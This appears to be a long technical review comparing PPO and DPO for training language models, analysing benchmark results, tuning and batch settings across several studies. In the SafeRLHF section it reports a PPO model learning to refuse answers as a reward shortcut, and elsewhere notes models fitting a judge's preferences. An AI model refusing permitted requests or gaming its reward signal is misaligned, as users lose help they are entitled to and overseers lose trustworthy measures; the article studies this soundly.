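All three alternatives beat the original reward model in both direct tests, but only the 70B UltraFeedback model led to a better overall score after PPO. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 5 points and the combined reasoning score, an average of GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, from 52.0 to 53.9, so Big-Bench Hard must have fallen by about a point. Coding fell by 0.4. Lambert (2024), a co-author, writes in *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO* that the team had expected improvements on all tasks but found that reasoning improved while other tasks declined.

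The best PPO model beat the DPO model by 3.0 points in reasoning, 1.4 in coding and 1.8 overall. In reasoning, 1.1 points of the lead came with the switch from DPO to PPO and 1.9 with the larger reward model. PPO's GSM8K score with either of the mixture reward models was within about a point of DPO's implied 50.5%, so the math advantage depended on the reward model.

The larger reward model did not make up for the smaller size of the model being trained. According to the developers' model card, *Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B*, this model outperforms Tülu 2 70B trained with DPO in some cases but does worse on harder reasoning tasks.

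PPO's prompts need no labelled answers, so a developer can also choose prompts that resemble the intended task. Ivison and colleagues tried this with questions from the GSM8K training set. With a 70B reward model, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose to 62%, 16 points above the SFT model and the highest in these experiments. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with these questions than with UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because it could not reliably score unfamiliar math answers.

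A broader mix of prompts was less successful, lowering overall scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. The researchers drew 60,908 prompts from a pool of UltraFeedback prompts, 20,000 math-related prompts and 20,000 code-related ones. Unlabelled prompts are useful to PPO only if the reward model can judge the answers to them. Coding scores rose from 47.3 to 48.4 with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model but dropped from 46.8 to 43.8 with the 13B mixture model.

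### The Llama 3 runs

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 8B, a newer base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on the example answers used to train Tülu 2, then applied DPO and PPO with the settings from their earlier runs.

| Llama 3 8B model | Reasoning | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 64.9 |
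| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 58.9 |

In the matched pair, PPO with the 8B reward model beat DPO by 0.8 points in reasoning and 0.3 in coding. With either method, the model scored lower in both categories than it had after SFT. PPO's overall lead of 0.8 points came mostly from instruction following.

The paper's text on these runs contradicts its table. Ivison and colleagues write that they saw trends similar to those in their other experiments, and in brackets they list "DPO performing better than PPO" among them. The table shows PPO ahead of DPO overall, as it was on all five datasets with Tülu 2, so the bracketed phrase almost certainly has the two names reversed. The phrase is still in the version published at NeurIPS.

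Only PPO with the 70B reward model improved reasoning over the SFT model, by 2.2 points, and none of the preference-trained models matched the SFT model in coding. The run with mixed prompts scored 20 points lower in reasoning than the same setup with UltraFeedback prompts, and its overall score was below the SFT model's. Ivison and colleagues say only that mixed prompts did not improve performance. On Tülu 2 13B, the same change of prompts had lowered the reasoning score by less than a point, so a PPO setup that worked on one base model did not necessarily work on another. Nathan Lambert writes in *RLHF roundup*, in his newsletter Interconnects, that the team had less success with PPO on other base models than on Llama 2.

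The DPO result on Llama 3 is also uncertain. The model card for *Llama 3 Tulu 2+DPO 8b*, a separately released DPO model on the same base, reports that GSM8K accuracy rose from 61.0% after SFT to 65.0% after DPO, while Big-Bench Hard fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. Averaging the two, as the reasoning category does, gives a gain of 1.6 points, whereas Ivison and colleagues measured a loss of 2.4. The evaluation suites differ, and perhaps the training details do too, but a 4-point difference in the apparent effect of DPO makes a PPO lead of 0.8 points look very slight.

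The base model mattered far more than the choice of method. After SFT, the smaller Llama 3 8B was already ahead of Tülu 2 13B by 10.8 points in reasoning and 11.3 in coding.

### Step-by-step answers

Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning step by step before giving the final answer to a math or reasoning problem, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. They suggest that this may explain PPO's gains in reasoning.

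The suggestion is plausible, since a model that writes down intermediate results can use them in the next step. But it fits the GSM8K scores less well, because the prompts include eight worked examples that already demonstrate step-by-step reasoning. A DPO model that would otherwise answer immediately can imitate them, which should remove much of its disadvantage. The habit of reasoning step by step may matter more for users, who rarely supply examples, than for the benchmark. It also doesn't obviously explain the coding gap, which was larger and more consistent.

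One could test the idea by comparing accuracy only on problems where both models wrote out their steps. If PPO's lead vanished, the habit would be a good explanation. Ivison and colleagues present the habit as an observation and do not isolate its effect. A few weeks after the paper appeared, one of Lambert's slides read "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

### The gap that industry researchers described

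The team had reason to expect a larger advantage. In Interconnects, Lambert recalls people telling him off the record that PPO could outperform DPO by "well more than 5% on average". The team ran the experiments partly to find out whether an open research group could reproduce such an advantage.

The overall gap between PPO and DPO averaged 0.7 points and was at most 1.2 on any of the five datasets. Both numbers are smaller than "5%" even as a relative improvement, because 5% of DPO's average overall score would be 2.9 points. In reasoning and coding, only the two Nectar gaps exceed 5 points.

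Lambert notes that the people he spoke to did not say which benchmarks they meant. An average over contest problems would look very different from one that includes factual questions, which preference training hardly affected. Companies also had resources that the Tülu team lacked, and Lambert lists several things that open groups were failing to do, such as scaling up their preference datasets and training pipelines. The industry figure could be accurate under those conditions, but nobody outside the companies can check it without a named model, dataset or benchmark. Even with a 70B reward model, the Tülu team's best PPO model led its best DPO model by only 1.8 points overall.

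## Where was the advantage small, absent or reversed?

On chat, PPO's advantage over DPO was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. When Xu and colleagues compared the two directly, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers on 42 of 100 prompts and the DPO model's on 30, a gap that would often appear between two equally good models. In the Tülu 2.5 experiments, PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness, and its average lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset. PPO's largest lead outside programming was on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers, but PPO did worse than DPO there when the training pairs were heavily filtered.

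### General chat

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on all of HH-RLHF, about 170,000 comparisons. They scored the trained models' answers with a reward model they had not used in training, from the open chatbot project OpenAssistant. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with the SFT model's answers. The table gives wins and losses out of 100 comparisons, and the rest were ties.

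| Method | Evaluation reward | Against dataset answers | Against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | | |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 won, 24 lost | 53 won, 16 lost |
| DPO-Iter | 0.678 | 55 won, 27 lost | 54 won, 13 lost |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 won, 22 lost | 58 won, 13 lost |

PPO raised the evaluation reward over the SFT model by more than twice as much as DPO did, and DPO-Iter closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. But the three methods' win rates differed little when GPT-4 judged their answers. PPO's win rate was only two percentage points higher than DPO's against the dataset answers, and five points higher against the SFT model.

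It is unclear what a difference of 0.107 in evaluation reward means for a user. PPO also trains the model against a reward model, so the model may have learned to produce features that reward models generally score highly, whether or not readers care about them.

Direct comparisons avoid this problem. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 100 randomly chosen test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and Xu and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. In a separate evaluation, four people judged each pair. The last column gives the p-value from a two-sided sign test that treats the human results as 100 independent verdicts.

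| Judge | PPO's opponent | PPO wins | Ties | PPO losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DPO | 42 | 28 | 30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | DPO-Iter | 36 | 36 | 28 | 0.38 |
| People | DPO | 45 | 26 | 29 | 0.08 |
| People | DPO-Iter | 38 | 29 | 33 | 0.64 |

Excluding ties, which the sign test ignores, GPT-4 preferred PPO in 42 comparisons and DPO in 30. A fair coin tossed 72 times would split at least this unevenly about 19% of the time (a common approximation gives 16%). The result is weak evidence for PPO, but it isn't evidence that the methods are equal, because PPO's true share of non-tied verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 70%.

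One hundred prompts were too few to reliably detect an effect of the size observed. If the true share were the observed 58%, a study would need about 280 verdicts that aren't ties, or nearly 400 prompts at this rate of ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

All four comparisons lean towards PPO, as does the evaluation reward, so a small real advantage is more likely than none. But the four comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same PPO model. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only about 60% of verdicts, compared with the roughly 35% expected by chance given their verdict totals. GPT-4 was also told to judge only which answer was more helpful, although HH-RLHF is partly about avoiding harm.

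### Safety and helpfulness

SafeRLHF has over 30,000 pairs of answers, labelled for which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe at all. Xu and colleagues combined these labels into one preference per pair, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's official evaluation models scored the trained models for helpfulness, relative to a released model called Beaver, and for harm, where lower is better.

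In the main results for Llama 2 7B, PPO scored +1.69 for helpfulness, compared with −2.86 for DPO and −2.96 for DPO-Iter, but DPO-Iter gave slightly more safe answers than PPO (99.9% against 99.5%). With Llama 1 7B, DPO-Iter beat PPO on both safety measures, with 100% safe answers against 98.6% and a harm score of −11.86 against −10.22. PPO was again more helpful, at +0.66 against −2.79. With both base models, DPO-Iter improved safety but made answers less helpful than the SFT model's, whereas PPO did not reduce helpfulness.

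However, the comparison between PPO and standard DPO is not matched, because the two methods had different starting models and training pairs. PPO started from SFT (Alpaca), a model fine-tuned on general instructions, and used all the pairs. DPO started from SFT (Safe), which was further fine-tuned on safe answers from SafeRLHF, and used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. This is clear from the scores in the main results, which are identical to those of runs elsewhere in the paper that used these settings.

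The other runs allow better comparisons. All of these used Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Starting model | Training pairs | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | SFT (Alpaca) | All | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| PPO | SFT (Alpaca) | All | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| DPO | SFT (Safe) | All | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| PPO | SFT (Safe) | All | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | SFT (Safe) | One safe, one unsafe | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
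| PPO | Probably SFT (Alpaca) | One safe, one unsafe | −8.04 | −4.51 | 94.9% |

When both methods start from SFT (Safe) and use all the pairs, PPO leads DPO by about 6 points in helpfulness and 28 percentage points in safe answers. In the main results, where the methods were not matched, it leads by only about 4.6 points and 3.7 percentage points, so the mismatch made DPO look better on both measures.

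With the filtered pairs, PPO did worse than DPO on all three measures. Xu and colleagues observed that the PPO model often refused to answer. The safe answer was the preferred one in every remaining pair, so the reward model learned only about safety, and refusing was always safe. PPO can find such a shortcut because it generates new answers during training.

The starting models probably differed here too. The appendix doesn't name the starting model for the filtered PPO run, but it lists the run beneath the unfiltered result from SFT (Alpaca). On the full dataset, switching from SFT (Alpaca) to SFT (Safe) raised PPO's helpfulness by 2.8 points. The same gain would bring the filtered run to about −5.3, still well below DPO's −2.86. The difference in safe answers is less than one percentage point, so a better starting model could easily reverse it.

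A developer would not choose such heavily filtered pairs for PPO, since the full dataset gave much better results. Both methods got their best helpfulness scores, 5.88 for PPO and 2.46 for DPO, with a milder filter that removed only pairs with two unsafe answers. With this filter, PPO also produced more safe answers (92.6% against 80.8%), though the starting models probably differed again.

### The other Tülu 2.5 categories

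Ivison and colleagues tested four categories besides reasoning and coding. The gaps are again PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Dataset | Instruction following | Factuality | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.7 | −0.2 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | +0.4 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | −1.0 | −0.4 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
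| UltraFeedback | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | +0.1 | −0.1 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

Neither PPO nor DPO changed factuality much. The category consists of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which every model scored within a point of the SFT model's 55.4. Preference training at this scale added little knowledge, so the choice of method made little difference.

The safety benchmarks measure how often a model produces toxic text and how well it distinguishes malicious requests from harmless ones that resemble them. PPO led by an average of 2.3 points across the five datasets, but without Chatbot Arena it would trail by 0.2. Training on Chatbot Arena made the model less safe with either method, lowering the SFT model's score of 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who voted on the answers tended to prefer more toxic ones. If so,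 PPO scored higher because it learned less of this undesirable preference. A developer who cared about safety would do better to use one of the other four datasets, where the methods differed by less than a point.

The clearest reversal is in truthfulness. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. On average, DPO raised the SFT model's score of 56.6 by 5.8 points and PPO by 3.3. DPO led on four of the five datasets. Nectar accounts for much of the difference, as it did for PPO's leads in reasoning and coding, but DPO would still lead by 1.1 points without it. With StackExchange and Chatbot Arena, PPO lowered the SFT model's score.

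UltraFeedback is again the most important exception in practice. It produced the best truthfulness score for either method, and PPO led there by 2.2 points. On Llama 3 8B, however, DPO led by 1.8 points after training on UltraFeedback when PPO used the 8B reward model. PPO's truthfulness therefore depended on both the data and the base model.

### How AlpacaEval can rise while instruction following stays flat

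The gap of 0.1 points in instruction following is an average across three benchmarks, and it hides two opposite changes. In AlpacaEval 1 and 2, a language model judges whether an answer is better than a reference model's, and version 2 corrects for answer length. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, such as a minimum word count.

PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and Ivison and colleagues report that it also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. The category gap is only 0.1, so the three benchmark gaps must add up to about 0.4, which means the gaps on AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval total about −3.0. If PPO was at least level with DPO on AlpacaEval 1, it trailed by 3 points or more on IFEval, so its answers followed exact instructions less reliably even though a judge liked them better.

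In a longer training run, Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO setup for three passes over the prompts and tested it along the way. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, while IFEval peaked after half a pass and GSM8K after one. AlpacaEval 2 was also highest with the weakest KL penalty they tried, but other scores fell. They attribute the AlpacaEval 2 results to GPT-4 being both the judge in AlpacaEval and the source of the preferences used to train the reward models.

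The comparison of reward models is another reason not to rely on a judge. The 70B reward model trained on a mixture of datasets produced the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 31.6%, against 26.7% for the 70B UltraFeedback model, but its overall score was a point lower than the UltraFeedback model's. PPO's 3.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 therefore partly measures how closely each method fitted GPT-4's preferences. The same caution applies to chat studies that rely entirely on such judges.

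PPO's advantage in this category was much larger in the Llama 3 8B runs, where PPO scored 56.0 with an 8B reward model and DPO scored 50.4. That single pair of runs shows that a flat average over five datasets on one base model does not rule out a sizeable gain on another.

### Later comparisons on chat

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, collected 6,766 training pairs from human annotators, who also recorded how strongly they preferred one answer. They trained three versions of DPO, two of which used the strength of preference. They trained PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, using a reward model and the prompts from the same pairs.

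MT-Bench scores answers to conversational prompts out of 10. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard report win rates. The brackets give the standard error for AlpacaEval 2 and the extent of a 95% interval for Arena Hard.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Mean answer length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 (0.90) | 55.7 (−2.9, +2.7) | 1,729 |
| Standard DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 (1.66) | 52.8 (−2.7, +2.7) | 1,502 |
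| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 (1.68) | 52.9 (−2.4, +3.1) | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 (1.76) | 58.6 (−2.9, +2.5) | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 (1.65) | 85.0 (−1.5, +1.5) | 2,200 |

Scaled DPO, which gives more weight to pairs with a strong preference, tied with PPO on MT-Bench and trailed it by 2.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, little more than the standard error of the difference. PPO's 5.7-point lead on Arena Hard is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts alone. About half of that lead comes from DPO scoring below the starting model, which also happened on some of the programming benchmarks.

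Answer length may have contributed to PPO's lead. PPO's answers were 22% longer than those of Scaled DPO, and its lead was less certain on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. PPO also had better feedback, because Wang and colleagues trained its reward model first on separate helpfulness ratings, which DPO did not use, and then on the preference pairs. The comparison is therefore only partly matched, and the mismatch favours PPO.

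REINFORCE beat PPO by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.4 on Arena Hard, much larger margins than PPO's over DPO. Both REINFORCE and PPO used the same reward model and learned from fresh answers. For each prompt, REINFORCE sampled four answers and compared each one's reward with the average of the other three, which removed the need for a value model. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in PPO's value model hurt its performance. If they are right, PPO's small lead over DPO reflects this PPO setup as much as the benefit of learning from fresh answers.

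A broader comparison on Chinese chat found no consistent advantage for PPO. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) made two different SFT versions of each of five base models, which ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained the ten resulting models on three preference datasets with both PPO and DPO, giving 30 comparisons. They were evaluating a way of generating preference data, so they had no evident stake in which method did better.

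GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers on each benchmark out of 10. The table shows the average gap between PPO and DPO across all 30 comparisons.

| Benchmark | Judge | Mean gap, PPO minus DPO | PPO ahead, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench (test) | GPT-4o | −0.11 | 12 |
| AlignBench (test) | DeepSeek-V3 | +0.01 | 14 |
| MT-Bench-zh (validation) | GPT-4o | +0.09 | 15 |
| MT-Bench-zh (validation) | DeepSeek-V3 | +0.20 | 26 |

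PPO did better on the validation benchmark than on the test benchmark. Researchers normally use validation scores to choose between settings or saved versions of a model, and this selection inflates those scores. The inflation is greater for a method with more versions to choose from, and PPO usually has more. That could explain the pattern, though the two benchmarks also contain different questions. The test scores give a fairer comparison, and PPO has no lead on them.

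Gaps in individual comparisons were much larger than the average gaps. On AlignBench, graded by GPT-4o, PPO scored 0.56 higher than DPO in one comparison and 0.89 lower in another. The two comparisons used the same preference dataset but different starting models. A researcher who ran only one of them could have reported a clear win for PPO or for DPO, depending on the starting model.

The dataset mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When Jin and colleagues replaced Huozi-RLHF, a small human-labelled dataset, with one they had generated, the average AlignBench grade given by GPT-4o rose by about 0.5 with DPO and about 0.6 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues also ranked the quality of preference data above the choice of algorithm.

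*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish model, reports that PPO with a Polish reward model brought no improvement over DPO. The team turned to DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises the model when preferred answers become less likely. The report gives no scores for the PPO run, so readers cannot tell whether PPO matched DPO or fell well short.

The starting model can also affect which method wins. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO on HH-RLHF with direct-reward training, which, like PPO, optimises a reward. Scores are win rates against the original Instruct model from the same family, excluding ties. Starting from Qwen's Instruct model, DPO scored 46.9% and direct-reward training 72.4%. When the same model first went through SFT, DPO led with 82.0% to 73.8%. SFT alone scored 79.0%, so DPO raised the score by three points and direct-reward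 training lowered it by about five. With Gemma, direct-reward training beat DPO from both starting points, with 68.4% to 47.1% before SFT and 75.9% to 54.2% after it.

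## How were the two methods tuned, and how equal were their budgets?

Neither study gave PPO and DPO equal budgets, and Xu and colleagues also tuned them unevenly. On APPS, tuning decided which method won. With the 34B model, plain PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems and DPO-Iter solved 34.2%, but three additions raised PPO's score to 44.4%. On the HH-RLHF chat data, plain PPO already beat DPO. Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly, but PPO took about eight times as long to train. The average gap they found between the methods, 0.7 points, is only slightly larger than the 0.5-point difference between two PPO results from what they describe as the same setup.

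### Three additions to PPO

Xu and colleagues built their plain version of PPO on DeepSpeed-Chat, an open-source training library, with batches of 64 answers. They then added advantage normalisation, larger batches and a slowly changing reference model, each on top of the last.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 64 programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 10, the rest earn 0, and the value model predicts 0 for all of them. Ignoring the KL penalty, the raw advantages are 10 for the passing programs and 0 for the rest. Normalisation changes these to about +3.9 and −0.26, so the failing programs also contribute a weak training signal. If 32 programs pass, the normalised advantages are +1 and −1. Normalisation therefore reduces the difference between the two batches. The absolute advantages in the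 second batch add up to about twice those in the first, instead of eight times.

Subtracting the average also protects against a badly calibrated value model, because it removes any error that all the answers share. If the value model predicted 5 for every program while nearly all of them failed, nearly every advantage would be −5, and without normalisation the update would make almost everything the policy wrote less likely. Value models are least accurate early in training, so such errors may be why plain PPO hurt performance so much on APPS.

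Larger batches make each update less noisy. Xu and colleagues increased the batch from 64 answers to 512 and split it into four mini-batches, so each update used 128 answers. If they had split the original 64 the same way, each update had used 16. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so using eight times as many answers cuts it by a factor of about 2.8. On hard problems, the larger risk is that an update contains no answers that pass. When 1% of answers pass, this happens in 85% of updates based on 16 answers and 28% of those based on 128.

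The last addition replaces the fixed reference model with an exponential moving average of the model in training. After each update, the reference parameters move a small step towards the current ones:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With α at 0.99, for example, the reference model closes 1% of its distance to the trained model at each step and trails it by roughly 100 steps. The KL penalty then limits how fast the trained model changes and no longer ties it to the SFT model. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference holds the model too close to its starting point on difficult tasks. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba also replace the fixed reference this way in later reinforcement-learning methods. They compare the moving reference to the target network in deep Q-learning, a slowly updated copy that keeps the training target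 stable.

This addition gives PPO a moving reference model, so it no longer optimises the same objective as standard DPO, whose derivation assumes a fixed one. DPO-Iter falls between the two because it can take the latest model as its reference at the start of each round. Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model* documents a feature that updates the reference model during DPO training, but Xu and colleagues report no DPO run of that kind.

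### What each addition contributed

The APPS figures below are pass@5, and the HH-RLHF column gives the score from the separate evaluation reward model.

| Method | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests pass@1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
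| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-Iter | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | not reported |

Weighted by the number of test problems at each level, PPO's APPS score rose from 5.3% to 15.4%, then 18.7%, then 21.5%. Advantage normalisation, the first addition, brought about 10 of the 16 points. Xu and colleagues write that the large batch brought the most significant benefit, but their figures for both APPS and CodeContests contradict this. The order of the additions matters, though, because a large batch alone might have greatly improved plain PPO and left less for normalisation to add. Only a run with a large batch and no normalisation could settle that.

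In their slides, Xu and colleagues say that the pass rate on APPS increases by about 10% when the batch size grows from 64 to 512. This must be a relative increase, because the 34B model's introductory score rose by 4.2 points from 38.1%, or 11%.

The CodeContests validation set has only 117 problems, and the percentages in that column correspond to whole numbers out of that total. PPO's count rises from 9 to 18 to 23 to 25, so the moving reference added two problems. These scores are probably also slightly too high, because Xu and colleagues used validation scores to choose which saved version of each PPO model to keep.

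On CodeContests, plain PPO raised pass@10 from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered pass@1k from 12.0% to 7.7%. The model solved more problems within 10 attempts but fewer within 1,000, presumably because its programs had become less varied. With all three additions, PPO beat the SFT model on both measures.

### When PPO needs tuning to win

On APPS, the conclusion that PPO beats DPO-Iter depends on the tuning. Plain PPO scored lower than DPO-Iter at every level of difficulty, with a weighted score of 5.3% against 13.2%. Both scored below the SFT model, which reached 14.6%.

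But the plain version poorly represents the PPO that a team would normally run. All five open-source implementations that Ivison and colleagues list, including their own, normalise advantages. The version with normalisation is therefore a more realistic starting point. It beat DPO-Iter by 2.2 points on the weighted score and the SFT model by only 0.8. The large batch and the moving reference then added another 6.1 points, which is most of PPO's final 8.3-point lead over DPO-Iter.

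The comparison on CodeContests is less clear. DPO-Iter solved four validation problems at 10@1k, a score of 3.5%. Plain PPO has no reported 10@1k score, but it solved nine problems when all 1,000 programs counted and about five when 10 were drawn at random. Choosing those 10 by filtering on the public tests would probably have put it slightly ahead of DPO-Iter.

On chat, PPO beat DPO without the three additions, scoring 0.706 on HH-RLHF compared with 0.611 for DPO. Adding all three raised PPO's score by 0.012, so plain PPO already had about nine tenths of the final lead. One difference between chat and code is that a reward model gives every chat answer a graded score, whereas every program that fails its tests gets a 0.

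PPO still needed a suitable KL weight. Xu and colleagues varied β for both methods with Code Llama 13B on APPS and reported the average pass@5.

| β | HH-RLHF, PPO | HH-RLHF, DPO | APPS, PPO | APPS, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | not applicable | 13.0% | not applicable |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9% | 12.3% |

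On HH-RLHF, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 removed most of PPO's lead, while DPO's results hardly changed. The worst PPO setting still beat the best DPO setting in both tasks, so β does not explain why DPO trailed within this range.

### The Tülu 2.5 recipe

Ivison and colleagues used a simpler PPO. They normalised advantages but kept the reference model fixed and the batches small. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it could already score complete answers and only had to learn to predict those scores from partial ones. They also gave a reward of −10 to any answer that reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing. A reward model is trained on finished answers and may score truncated ones too high. None of the four other implementations in their comparison used such a penalty, and only one started the value model from the reward model.

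| Setting | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: new answers per batch | 512 | 64 |
| PPO: updates per batch | 4 | 1 |
| PPO: passes over the prompts | 5 for chat and safety, up to 16 for code | 1 |
| PPO: learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| PPO: sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| PPO: β | 0.1 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a 70B reward model |
| DPO: β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| DPO: learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
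| DPO: passes over the pairs | 2 for chat and safety, 1 for code | 3 |

Ivison and colleagues used a single pass over the prompts because extra passes, up to three in total, brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse, not because they wanted to save compute. Updating more than once on the same answers also destabilised training. Xu and colleagues trained for 16 passes at ten times the learning rate, apparently without such trouble. The studies differ in so many settings that it's hard to identify the reason, but a test-based reward is harder to exploit than a learned one, which makes long training less risky.

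### Why a larger batch helped in one study and hurt in the other

Ivison and colleagues also tried generating more answers at a time, mainly for speed. Generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time, and generating 512 answers takes the hardware almost no longer than generating 64. They kept the total number of updates the same in all four runs below. The updates per batch follow from their settings.

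| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Answers per update | Updates per batch | Training time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 64 | 8 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 128 | 8 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

With the larger batch in the 12-hour run, the model went through eight updates before generating new answers, so the eighth update used answers from a version seven updates older. Each update still used 64 answers, so it was no less noisy than before.

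In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the larger batch did put more answers into each update. They split each batch into four updates, so no answer was more than three updates old when it was used. If the plain version also used four mini-batches, staleness did not change. They also tested the larger batch on contest problems, where successes are rare and a small update may contain none. On HH-RLHF, their model scored 0.716 with either batch size, so neither study found that a larger batch improved the model on preference data.

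The two slower large-batch runs suggest that staleness caused the loss. Doubling the answers per update while keeping eight updates per batch left the score at 61.1. The score rose to 61.4 only in the run that cut the updates per batch to four, which also raised the answers per update to 256. Ivison and colleagues write that this setup recovers most of the loss, but it recovers half, 0.3 of 0.6 points.

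Ivison and colleagues made a fix in the large-batch runs that may have further hurt PPO's performance. Using probabilities and value estimates from the older models severely destabilised training, because the value model did not learn quickly enough, so they recomputed both from the latest models before each update. This makes the clipping ratio 1 at every update, so clipping never takes effect and PPO treats an answer from an older model as if the current model had written it.

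Later work has measured the effect of much greater staleness in asynchronous training, where some machines write answers while others update the model. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the weights used to correct for staleness, which compare an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the older one. If each token of a 500-token answer has become 1% more likely, the whole answer has become about 145 times more likely, and a handful of such answers can dominate an update. *GAC* (2026) tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value model with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. At a staleness setting of 16, where 0 means fresh samples, established methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points below fresh training on an 8B model. At 32, GRPO collapsed entirely. Given these results, a loss of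 about half a point at a staleness of up to seven updates is believable.

### Were the DPO searches as thorough?

Xu and colleagues put more work into PPO than into DPO on code. For DPO they fixed the learning rate, used a β of 0.1, tried several batch sizes and reported the best result. Their separate test of β covered only 0.05 to 0.2, which leaves out the value of 0.01 that Ivison and colleagues preferred. They cut DPO's training on code to one pass because the training was making the model worse. One would normally also try a lower learning rate in that case, but they report no such run. They also gave DPO nothing comparable to the three additions to PPO.

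On SafeRLHF, DPO also got a better starting model, filtered pairs and four rounds of DPO-Iter. On code, more tuning might not have closed the gap with PPO. DPO-Iter was 8.3 points behind PPO at 34B, and at 13B the choice of β moved the score by less than 0.6. The setup is a much more plausible explanation for the zero on CodeContests, since a gentler training run would have left the model closer to the SFT model.

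How the saved models were selected widened this difference. For PPO, Xu and colleagues kept the version with the best validation score from up to 16 passes, so a run that peaked early and then got worse would not have lowered its result. They describe no such selection for DPO, only a choice among batch sizes. If they had selected DPO models the same way, DPO could hardly have scored zero, because a version saved early in training would still have written working programs. PPO's lead on CodeContests would then have been closer to its 7.2-point gain over SFT than to 22.4 points.

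Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly in their Tülu 2.5 experiments. For DPO they tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸. These tenfold steps are coarse, but the researchers settled on a recipe that had already worked for Zephyr and Tülu 2. For PPO they tried four values of β between 0.01 and 0.05, several batch arrangements and up to three passes. With the 13B reward model, results improved as β rose, and 0.05 was the highest value they tried. A larger β might have been better, so PPO may have been less fully tuned than DPO.

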